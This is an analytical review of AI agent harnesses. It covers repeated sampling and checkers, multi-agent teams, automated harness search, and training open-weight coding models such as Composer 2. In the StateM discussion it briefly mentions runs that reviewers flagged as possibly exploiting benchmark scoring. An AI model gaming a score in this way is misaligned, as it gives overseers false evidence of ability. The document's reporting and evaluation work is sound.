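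A model on its own produces only text, but with a harness that can run code, it can write a short program for a calculation it would otherwise get wrong. If the program fails, the harness puts the error message into the next prompt and the model tries again. The experiments below compare whole harnesses, so they give an idea of how much the surrounding code matters but do not isolate the effect of tools. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on OfficeQA, a test of questions about enterprise documents. It scored 34.1% with a plain harness of about 130 lines, three tools and at most 24 turns, and 73.4% with mini-swe-agent, a public harness not adapted to the task. On GAIA, a set of multi-step questions for general assistants, GPT-5.4 mini scored between 17.2% and 50.8% depending on which of five public harnesses it ran in.

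A model keeps nothing between calls unless the text is put back in its prompt, and a long job eventually produces more text than a prompt can hold, so the harness has to select which notes to save and when to show them again. Elaborate notes don't always justify the tokens they add. Lee and colleagues used a test in which labelled examples arrive one at a time and the system has to sort new cases into the same categories. GPT-OSS-120B scored 27.4% with no examples and 40.8% with all the past examples in its prompt, which added about 12,300 tokens. ACE, a hand-designed system in which the model writes and curates reflections on its experience, scored 40.9% and added 50,800 tokens.

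### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A model that solves a problem once in twenty attempts is unreliable, which repeated calls can fix. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. With a perfect checker, meaning a program that always recognises a correct answer and never accepts a wrong one, the chance of success is

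$$P = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is about 64% with twenty attempts and 95% with sixty. If the chance per attempt is zero, more attempts don't help, but retrieval and tools can raise it by supplying a fact or a calculation that the model lacked.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and people often expect too much from repeated attempts because they apply it to an average success rate. Suppose a model never solves half of a set of problems and solves each of the others 10% of the time. Its average is 5%, but twenty attempts per problem solve only 44% of the set. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found this pattern in real data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, solved problems from the MATH test 27% of the time on average. Applied to that average, the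 formula predicts 96% after ten attempts. Applied to each problem's measured rate, it gives 61% overall, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

A second model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Adding Gemma-7B to the Llama samples gained 1.6 points, but it would have gained 5 if the two models' failures had been independent. In SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 bugs had not been fixed by any of 175 submitted agent systems.

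Real checkers also make mistakes. Say that a checker accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and that the harness submits one of the accepted answers at random. Write $a = \tau p$ for the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and $s = a + f(1-p)$ for the chance that it is accepted at all. Iyengar derives the probability of submitting a correct answer:

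$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big).$$

If p is again 0.05 and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, twenty attempts succeed 45% of the time instead of 64%. More attempts raise the success rate toward a/s, here 51%, but never past it. The limit is this low because nineteen answers in twenty are wrong, so the checker accepts about as many wrong answers as correct ones.

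Checkers may also miss more errors as models improve. In Iyengar's data, the original tests of HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The stronger model's mistakes looked more like correct programs. A strict checker can also do harm when there is no other attempt to fall back on. With a single attempt at each SWE-bench bug, using a model to filter the patches cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected good patches.

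Without a checker, a harness can take a vote. For a yes/no question and five independent attempts, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

On a question with two possible answers, a majority vote over five independent samples raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.68 but lowers it from 0.4 to 0.32. Sampling therefore needs either a usable checker or a model that already gets the question right more often than not. On open-ended questions, the correct answer can win with under half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered, but if the model keeps making the same mistake, the vote returns that mistake. On MATH, voting over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers stalled near 43% accuracy, although at least one sample was correct for 98% of the problems.

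Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine changed the final score by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it added 4.8 points when there were 64 candidates to choose from. Iyengar advises measuring the checker on a small labelled sample before deciding how to spend the budget, which seems sensible given how differently the same judges performed on the two tests.

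A harness can generate twenty proofs and keep the best one, but it can't do this with actions that affect the world, such as booking a flight. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes methods that instead sample several proposals for the next action at each turn and have a checker pick one before the agent acts.

### Several agents against one

A single agent reads sources one after another, adding each to its prompt until it runs out of turns or space. Dividing the work among several calls, each with its own prompt, eases this problem. One agent can read a company's filings while another reads the news, and a further call can combine their findings. But the agents share only what they write to each other, and writing it uses tokens and turns.

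Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams under controlled conditions. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests, in 260 combinations of model, test and arrangement, with the same tools, prompts and total allowance of steps. They tried four kinds of team. Independent agents work apart, and a final call joins their outputs without comparing them. Decentralised agents debate in rounds. In a centralised team an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back, and a hybrid team adds messages between the workers. These are the average scores on five of the tests, with the best kind of team for each:

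| Test | One agent | Best team | Kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralised |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralised |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralised |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

On the sixth, Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, single agents scored 34.4%, independent teams 35.0% and centralised teams 27.8%. Kim and colleagues' headline gain of 80.8% and loss of 70.0% are relative changes. The gain is 28 percentage points on financial analysis, and the loss is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0% with independent teams on Minecraft.

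Judging from the logs, the two tests seem to have come out so differently because only one of the tasks could be split into parallel parts. In Minecraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall, put the diorite on the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralised team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, though only the crafting needed to be a separate job. Each step in such a task depends on the one before, so agents can't work in parallel. Financial questions split naturally into regulation, filings and operations, and a lone agent used up its turns without looking far into any of them.

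Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model, from which they derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. On two of the tests, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would do better or worse than a single agent in 15 of 16 cases. But the evidence for the rule is weaker than this suggests. The threshold is one estimated coefficient divided by another. The first, the effect of the number of agents, is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the second loses its significance when the analysis allows for the fact that all the data come from only six tests. Each of the 16 cases also rests on only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points.

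Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that read and changed the database, and an adviser on company policy. It did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business area and tied in the other. In two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no token limit, it at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. Poor construction may explain part of this, since the orchestrator had to plan without seeing the tool descriptions. This broke a rule that Yang and Shi had registered beforehand, and they built a fix but did not run it on the full set. The result therefore counts more against this team than against teams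 in general.

Many reported wins for teams of agents come from the team making more calls. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one answer from a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with the same model sampled several times. In one of the studies, single answers were right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised that to 71.5%. A plain vote over the five answers the agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate used extra calls and was about three points less accurate than the vote.

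Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers two pieces of theory for this. If every agent gets the same prompt, nothing that they write to each other can contain more information about the answer than the prompt already did. Discussion may still help, because a model given more computation often does better with the same text, but then it has to compete with other ways of spending the computation. Agents that hold different documents have something to tell each other, which fits the gains on financial analysis. The other piece concerns conformity. Suppose that in each round of debate a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability u, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability v. Debate then lowers average accuracy whenever that accuracy is already above

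$$p^* = \frac{u}{u+v}.$$

With u = 0.2 and v = 0.1, the threshold is two thirds. A group that starts at 50% gains five percentage points from a round of debate, and one that starts at 80% loses four. This may be one reason stronger models gain less from debate, though in practice u and v would also change with the model.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and teams of agents the same number of reasoning tokens and found that the single agent did better on questions that require linking several facts. Teams became competitive when the experimenters degraded the material in the single agent's prompt, which is roughly the situation in which one would expect separate, cleaner prompts to help.

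### Meta-Harness

A harness involves so many choices that it makes sense to have a program search for one, much as GEPA searches for a prompt. Meta-Harness, which Lee and colleagues built, does this with a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The system starts with a few existing harnesses, scores each on a set of search tasks, and saves its source code, scores and full logs in a folder. The agent looks through the folders, guesses what went wrong and writes a new harness, usually a single Python file. The system checks that the new harness runs, scores it, adds a folder for it and repeats. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

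Unlike GEPA, the search has no rule for choosing a parent. The agent can open any earlier attempt, and in the most demanding experiment it read a median of 82 files per round. Lee and colleagues tested whether the logs mattered by removing them. On the search tasks for text classification, the best harness reached 56.7% when the agent had the full logs, 41.3% when it had only code and scores, and 38.7% when it had code, scores and written summaries. This supports Agrawal and colleagues' case for learning from traces, and it suggests that summaries lose much of what makes the traces useful.

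Meta-Harness was tested on three kinds of work. In text classification, GPT-OSS-120B had to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of chemical reactions from their products. On held-out examples, the harness that Meta-Harness discovered averaged 48.6%, against 40.9% for ACE, and added 11,400 tokens to the prompt, against 50,800 for ACE. Most of the gain came from criminal charges, where it scored 45% to ACE's 29%. On chemistry it scored 14% to ACE's 16%. The harness lists every valid label, adds one relevant example for each, and then puts similar examples with different labels side by side. Without further search, it also averaged 73.1% on nine other classification datasets, compared with 70.2% for ACE and 67.0% for the bare model.

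Lee and colleagues also report beating other automatic optimisers, including GEPA and OpenEvolve, by more than ten points. They measured that lead on the search tasks, which every method used to improve its candidates, so the held-out comparison with ACE is better evidence.

For the olympiad problems, the search produced a program that classifies each problem as combinatorics, geometry, number theory or other, and retrieves solved examples differently for each category. It raised the five models' average from 34.1% to 38.8%. The search had not used four of the five models, so the harness also worked on new models. But ordinary dense retrieval of five examples reached 38.1%, only 0.7 points lower. The program's advantage is more in consistency, since it helped all five models and dense retrieval slightly hurt two.

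The third test was TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the discovered harness passed 76.4% of them, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness it started from, and 81.8% for ForgeCode, the leader. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 it passed 37.6%, ahead of the previous best of 35.5%. Lee and colleagues searched for the harness and scored it on the same 89 tasks because they thought the set was too small to split. They checked the code for answers copied from particular tasks, but the 1.7-point lead over Terminus-KIRA, about one and a half tasks, is still weak evidence of improvement.

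The agent's first six attempts all did worse than the starting harness. Two of them combined a plausible bug fix with a new instruction to clean up files, and the agent worked out that the shared instruction had caused the failures by leading the model to delete things it still needed. After the sixth failure, the agent stopped altering the control loop and added a command that runs before it. The command lists the working folder, the installed programming languages and the available memory, and the harness puts the result in the first prompt. This change took about 80 lines of code, saved the model two to four turns of looking around, and improved the results on 7 of the 89 tasks.

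A search over code can also find a program that does without the model. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) applied Meta-Harness to ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with a very small Qwen model. The winning harness never called the model. It was an ordinary program full of rules about where objects tend to be, and it won 93.3% of held-out games because those games had the same rules and objects as the ones used in the search. Such a program would serve a customer well if their tasks were that regular, but its score is not evidence of what a model can do with better code around it.

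### HarnessOpt-Bench and the starting point

Lee and colleagues chose their own baselines, as do most people who build such optimisers. Ursekar and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, fixed the starting harnesses, budgets and scoring so that they could compare optimisers fairly. Each optimiser is a strong model, working inside a coding harness, that tries to improve the harness of a weaker target model. It gets full logs for one set of tasks and only the average score for another. It can run up to 100 evaluations on each set, within a limit equal to four passes through the tasks. A separate server then scores the final version it chooses on hidden test tasks.

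They tried five optimisers (Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and the open-weight Kimi K3), each in three coding harnesses, on four tasks, three times over, for 180 runs. If $s_0$ is the starting score and $s_1$ the final one, the normalised gain is

$$g = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{1 - s_0},$$

the share of the distance to a perfect score that the optimiser covered. Opus 5 did best overall. Converted back into scores, the best of the 15 optimiser configurations reached about 78% on OfficeQA and 76% on the web-research test, ahead of the best of five public harnesses, at 73% and 70%. On Terminal-Bench it reached about 45% when a public harness, OpenCode, already scored 61%, and on GAIA about 45% against 51%. An afternoon spent trying existing harnesses would have served a customer better on those two.

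Some of the improvement came from repeated sampling. In one successful run on OfficeQA, Opus 5's successive versions of the harness had the target model research each question several times in parallel (up to six) and then merge the answers. The user benefits, but every question costs more to answer.

When Ursekar and colleagues ran the improved harnesses with two other target models, the harnesses kept only part of their gain. The exception was GAIA, where the starting harness was a stub that did nothing, so any working program was an improvement. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the model in automated scientific discovery, where a fixed harness helped some pairs of model and problem and harmed others. A harness tuned to one model is therefore less durable than its readable code suggests, and a customer has to test it again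 with each new model.

The quality of the starting harness made the largest difference. On two tasks Ursekar and colleagues repeated the experiment from three starting points, with 45 runs from each. The final scores here follow from the average gains:

| Task | Starting harness | Starting score | Normalised gain | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Stub | 0% | 0.310 | 31% |
| GAIA | OpenCode | 47.5% | 0.163 | 56% |
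| GAIA | Research agent | 59.6% | 0.023 | 61% |
| Terminal-Bench | Stub | 0% | 0.309 | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple command loop | 24.1% | 0.132 | 34% |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0% | 0.019 | 39% |

The gain shrinks from 31 points to about one as the starting harness improves. The normalised gain shrinks too, so having less room for improvement does not explain the drop. On GAIA, an average search from the stub also ended well below OpenCode's starting score. *MemoHarness* (2026), which builds harnesses from stored experience, found a similar pattern across tasks, with the largest improvements on long tasks and small ones on short coding problems where scores were already near the top.

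The Terminal-Bench figures suggest that a good harness can still leave room for improvement. OpenCode scored 61% there in the comparison of public harnesses but 38% as a starting harness, so the two setups must have differed in some way. If the same target model could have reached the higher score, the searches that stopped at 39% missed more than twenty points of possible improvement.

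## The case that stronger models leave less to gain

Ursekar and colleagues found that a search adds less when the starting harness is already good. Many people who build on language models expect a better model to have the same effect. They think prompts and harnesses mostly make up for things the current model does badly, and that the next model will do those things on its own. The work would then soon lose its value, and old instructions might get in the way.

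The Latticework's *A Mental-Models Reading* (2026) quotes Rajasekaran, an Anthropic engineer, who wrote that each part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions "can quickly go stale as models improve". His team's harness used to split long jobs into short sprints. *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*, a post on the blog timetobuildbob, reports that the team dropped the sprints with Claude Opus 4.6, which could keep a long job coherent without them.

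Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* applies the idea to tools. Usually the harness puts the whole result of each tool call into the prompt. Anthropic suggests letting the model write code that calls the tools and returns only the useful part. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, letting Opus 4.6 filter its tool results raised accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. This 16-point gain also came from the harness, since someone had to build a place for that code to run, but this harness leaves more decisions to the model.

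Popular advice about wording prompts has also become less useful. Penn Today reports that when Wharton School researchers tested six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, telling a model to act as an expert gave no consistent gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the study, says of assigning such personas that "it matters less today".

However, prompting sometimes gave only small gains on older models too. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, compared plain instructions, worked examples, retrieved examples and an automatic prompt optimiser on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Average accuracy ranged only from 74.0% to 78.3%, and the best technique did not significantly beat the runner-up on any dataset they could test. A small gain on a current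 model therefore doesn't show that models have outgrown prompting, which would require evidence that a technique used to work well and no longer does.

### Thinking step by step

In 2022, the instruction to think step by step raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. By June 2025, another report in the Wharton series found that models that reason by default gained little or no accuracy from the instruction and took longer to answer.

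Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, explained why the gain had disappeared. Gains from chain-of-thought are measured against the score for direct answers. They collected direct answers in two ways. For the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 more tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

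Models often did not follow the request. On the two mathematics tests, 29 open-weight models gave answers longer than 16 tokens to 43% of questions on average, and most of those answers included some reasoning. A stricter prompt that forbade any working under any circumstances still produced long answers a third of the time.

The most accurate model they tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, the step-by-step instruction gained it 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 over the forced one. Write G for the gain over the forced baseline and w for the share of questions on which the model gives a long answer anyway. The instruction can then only help on the remaining questions, so it should add roughly

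$$(1-w)\,G.$$

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the estimate is 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. The estimate was less accurate on GSM8K and failed on HotpotQA, where some correct answers are long names.

So telling a model to reason has lost most of its value on mathematics, though reasoning itself has not. Across the 29 models, each extra point of forced accuracy on MATH-500 went with about 1.07 more points of gain from reasoning. It went with only 0.03 more points of gain from being told to reason, measured against requested answers.

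On this view, an instruction helps only while w is below 1, and training can push w towards 1 for any behaviour a model can carry out by itself. Training can't do this for a company's stock list or a machine to run code on, so w stays at zero for those however strong the model gets, and the size of G depends on the task.

### A harness search that found nothing

In *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) try to make searches such as Meta-Harness cheaper. Testing every new harness on every task wastes money, because tasks that all candidates solve, or none do, don't help to choose between them. If earlier candidates solved a task with frequency p, their method picks it with a weight based on p(1 − p), which is highest when half of them succeeded and zero when all or none did. A small extra weight lets the method still pick unsolved and rarely tried tasks. The method then estimates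 the score on the full set from the sample. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, it tested each candidate on a fifth of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found a harness that solved 61.8% of the benchmark. The full search reached 62.9% and used five times as many input tokens.

They also ran the full search on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model. Each search started from the same public harness, Terminus 2, and tried ten new ones on the 89 tasks:

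| Model | Terminus 2 | Best of ten candidates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 34.8% | 42.7% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8% | 62.9% | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.8% | 70.8% | 0.0 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one candidate matched Terminus 2 and the other nine scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. Miyai and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less scaffolding and leave little for a search to improve. Three models are a small sample for that conclusion, and the gains don't fall steadily as models get stronger, since Luna started 18 points above Qwen and gained more. Each candidate also had only one attempt at each task. If Terminus 2 was lucky in its single run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a slightly better harness could have looked no better.

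The improvement they describe for Luna came from cutting waiting time, not from making the model more intelligent. Terminus 2 waits for a fixed time after every command, and these pauses used up between a quarter and a third of the time allowed. About one attempt in five ended in a timeout. The new harness checks the screen and carries on as soon as the command has finished. A stronger model would face the same pause after every command, although it might need fewer commands and so finish in time.

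Other results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash strongly suggest that 70.8% was not near its limit. In *StateM*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from a published score of 82.7% for the same model on the same 89 tasks. StateM is a harness built around a runbook, a file that lists the stages of a job, the instructions for each and the checks that the agent must pass before it moves on. With a runbook developed using GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better, scoring 82.0%. They then studied that model's own failures and revised the runbook, which cost $37 in API charges, and the score rose to 88.1%.

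The two teams may have run the model with different settings, which could explain part of the gap between 70.8% and 82.7%. The further rise to 88.1% came from the harness and was measured on the tasks used to develop it. A better harness also helped on OfficeQA, where it more than doubled the same model's score in Ursekar and colleagues' tests. All ten candidates from that particular search failed, but a longer or different search might still find a better harness.

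Builders can afford to write a new runbook for each model if one costs only $37, so it matters less if such work is soon lost. That figure leaves out the researchers' own time, though.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Harness developers can also do a lot of work without improving results while the model stays the same. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, with the same open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Each release attempted the same 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in all.

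The share of bugs fixed averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, with no significant trend (p = 0.231). One of the earliest releases was among those that reached 39%. The average number of tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones, an increase of about 70% that the paper's abstract rounds up to nearly double. The opening prompt had grown by about 8%, and the newer releases took 18% more turns. These two increases compound because an agent resends the whole conversation at every turn. One update, which rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output, raised token use by 52% without fixing more bugs. It passed all the project's automatic checks.

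The study used the same model throughout, so it can't show what happens as models improve, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that models have made harnesses unimportant. The model also failed on about 70% of the bugs, so there was still room for improvement. The study suggests that adding to a harness may not improve it, but a real gain of a few points would be hard to detect with 50 tasks, and some additions, such as translated menus, had nothing to do with fixing bugs. Releases with more new features did tend to fix more bugs, but they also used more tokens.

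### Full benchmarks and harder tasks

The main reply to the sceptics is that they measure on tests that strong models have nearly finished. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a newer DeepSeek model, gives scores for seven models on three versions of Terminal-Bench:

| Version | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 82.7% | 90.6% |
| 3.0 | 7.6% | 43.3% |
| 4.0 | 7.0% | 51.8% |

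On version 2.1 the models look almost equal, and a perfect harness could add at most 17 points to any of them. On version 4.0 the best model still fails nearly half the tasks, but the models may lack skill that no surrounding code can supply. In that case, a better harness would add as little on version 4.0 as on version 2.1.

Comparisons of simple and elaborate harnesses test the point more directly. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line, and in OpenCode, a full product. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of bug-fixing tasks, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the strongest DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 34.3% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. Two thirds of the tasks were still unsolved, so a lack of room for improvement can't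 explain the small gap. This study is the best evidence I know of for the sceptics' view.

 This supports the sceptics better than the Terminal-Bench search does.

On ProgramBench, where the task is to write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, the same researchers found the opposite. Only the latest models consistently did better in OpenCode, which raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.1% to 52.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained their models so heavily on bug fixing that the models now do on their own what a harness used to make them do. Writing a large program from scratch is a newer task, and a model has to be fairly good before it can use the extra tools. Even on ProgramBench, not every addition to the harness helped. Helpers with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's,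 added 4 to 6 points, while compressing the history lowered scores by 4 to 5 points because it threw away details that the model needed later.

Starace (2026) predicted in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, before collecting any data, that stronger models would depend less on the choice of harness, as sceptics expect. He tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, and the prediction failed. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst harnesses were 3 points apart on the easier questions and 28 points apart on the harder ones, the widest gap in the study. GPT-5.5's gap on the harder questions was only about 6 points. Both Opus figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault. The simplest harness had different tools from the other two, so the tools may account for part of the 28 points. All the models ran with reasoning off, which is not how most customers use them.

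The StateM results point the same way within one company's models. The harness added 9.0 points to GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 10.4 to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with no change to the runbook. The second gain falls to 8.4 if all nine runs that reviewers flagged as possibly exploiting the scoring are treated as failures. Both gains are relative to published baseline scores, and Qin and colleagues did not rerun the baselines.

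There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that models will learn to do everything a harness does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* describes an experiment that trains a model, adds a harness that lets it backtrack, and then trains a second model of the same size to reproduce what the first model and its harness do together.

According to this 2026 paper, a model that can carry out every step of a harness may still be unable to represent the whole computation. Doing so may require a larger model or more reasoning steps. Sceptics can answer that each new generation usually is larger or reasons for longer.

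### Observations that would separate the two readings

Repeating the search for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would be a good first test. If it found large gains, the lack of any gain on version 2.1 came from the benchmark or from a weak search. If dozens of candidate harnesses, each given several attempts per task, still produced no gain while most tasks went unsolved, code around the model can't supply what the model lacks. That result would weaken the case for building harnesses, but it wouldn't show that the model now does on its own what harnesses used to make it do.

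Testing that claim takes several generations of models. Researchers would tune a simple and an elaborate harness separately for each model and compare them on tasks too new to have been used in training. The sceptics are right if the elaborate harness's lead keeps shrinking on both old and new kinds of task. If the lead shrinks on bug fixing but grows again on the next kinds of task customers ask for, harness work is still useful for those newer tasks. Hu and colleagues' results look more like the second pattern, but they come from two model families with reasoning switched off.

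Repeated runs of the same task give a third kind of evidence. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds its search around tasks that the same model and harness solve in some runs and fail in others. The successes show that the model can do the task, so a harness that makes it more reliable could still raise the score. GPT-5.5 with StateM averaged 92.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but solved 88 of the 89 tasks at least once in five attempts, so most of its failures were on tasks it sometimes solved. If stronger models leave less to gain, the share of such tasks should fall with each generation, even on hard benchmarks.

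Whenever a new model comes out, a builder can run a smaller version of the test by removing one part of the harness at a time and scoring the system again. The builder can then leave out the parts that no longer make a difference.

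## The case for training an open-weight model instead

A builder who works only on the prompt and the harness has to send the same corrections with every request and test them again whenever the model changes. Some builders conclude that they should train the model's weights instead, partly for commercial reasons. Intercom, a customer-service software company, argues in *Announcing Fin Apex* that firms using the same off-the-shelf model as everyone else have "no durable differentiation". The announcement's writer had expected, two or three years earlier, that companies would differentiate themselves by what they built around other people's models.

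A provider can also end access to a closed model, whereas nobody can withdraw weights that a company has already downloaded. The market research firm IDC (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would cut off Cursor's direct access to its models on 12 November. SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models, had just bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor's users could still connect with their own OpenAI keys, but Cursor lost its contractual right to future models.

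### What training can move into the weights

The first technical argument for training is that a model that has learnt a set of rules doesn't need them sent again at every turn. Otherwise, a 2,000-token page of rules adds 100,000 input tokens to a 50-turn job.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) tests which parts of a harness can be replaced by training. Its method, HarnessAdapt-RL, trains a coding model with nine billion weights by reinforcement learning while changing the model's harness. One helper model studies failed bug fixes and writes "skills", short texts on how to approach that kind of repair. Another helper adds tools and hooks (code that runs automatically at set points in the agent's work). It keeps a change only if the change raises the pass rate or the share of attempts usable for training and lowers neither.

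The trained model beat one trained with GRPO alone by 9.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, 12.6 on the Multilingual version and 6.4 on the Pro version. The gains from the skills remained when the researchers deleted the skill texts before the test, but removing the tools and hooks lowered the score by up to 7.7 points. Training taught the model the advice in the skills but couldn't replace the tools, as one would expect if a model can learn habits but still needs a machine to run code on.

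### How Cursor trained Composer 2

The best-documented commercial case is Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor released in March 2026. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, about 32 billion of which are active for each token.

Cursor compared three candidate base models. DeepSeek V3.2 was better than Kimi K2.5 at reconstructing a file after a long series of edits and at predicting the code in Cursor's private repository. Kimi K2.5 knew more about software libraries, scoring 83.2% on a question set against DeepSeek's 68.9%, and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored how well the candidates did as coding agents, because reinforcement learning changes that ability so much that the starting score is a poor guide to the final one.

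Training had two phases, continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining is more of the next-token training that produced the original model, but on a mix that is mostly code. Cursor did most of it on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then moved to sequences of 256,000 tokens, and finished with a short round of supervised training on coding tasks. To check that this phase was worth the money, Cursor trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code after the first phase, the higher its reward after the second.

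The second phase was reinforcement learning on groups of attempts, much as in GRPO. Cursor updated all the weights and never trained on the same problem twice. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, but Cursor dropped the division. Dividing can penalize a small style flaw more than a failure. For example, if four attempts all solve the problem and earn 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98, with the last losing a little for style, the last attempt gets a signal of −1.73 after dividing. In a group where two attempts succeed and two fail, with rewards of 1 and 0, each failure gets only −1.

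Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine, with a codebase, a terminal and the same tools that Cursor's customers have. Cursor kept a second copy of its production servers for tools that need them, such as semantic search. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the platform has capacity for hundreds of thousands of sandboxed coding environments. Some training environments were stricter than the product, rejecting sloppy tool calls or leaving out certain tools.

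The reward covered more than correct code. For instance, the model lost points for creating to-do items and not finishing them. At one stage it began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used almost nothing but the terminal. Cursor monitored the run for such habits and occasionally added rewards to discourage them.

To shorten the work, Cursor subtracted a penalty for effort:

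$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where x is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = ½, the formula becomes $2(\sqrt{1+x}-1)$. Going from no effort to 3 units then costs 2, while going from 96 units to 99 costs about 0.3. Extra steps on an easy task are therefore expensive and extra steps on a long one are cheap. An instruction to "be brief" has no such sliding scale. Cursor found that the penalty taught the model efficient habits such as making several tool calls at once.

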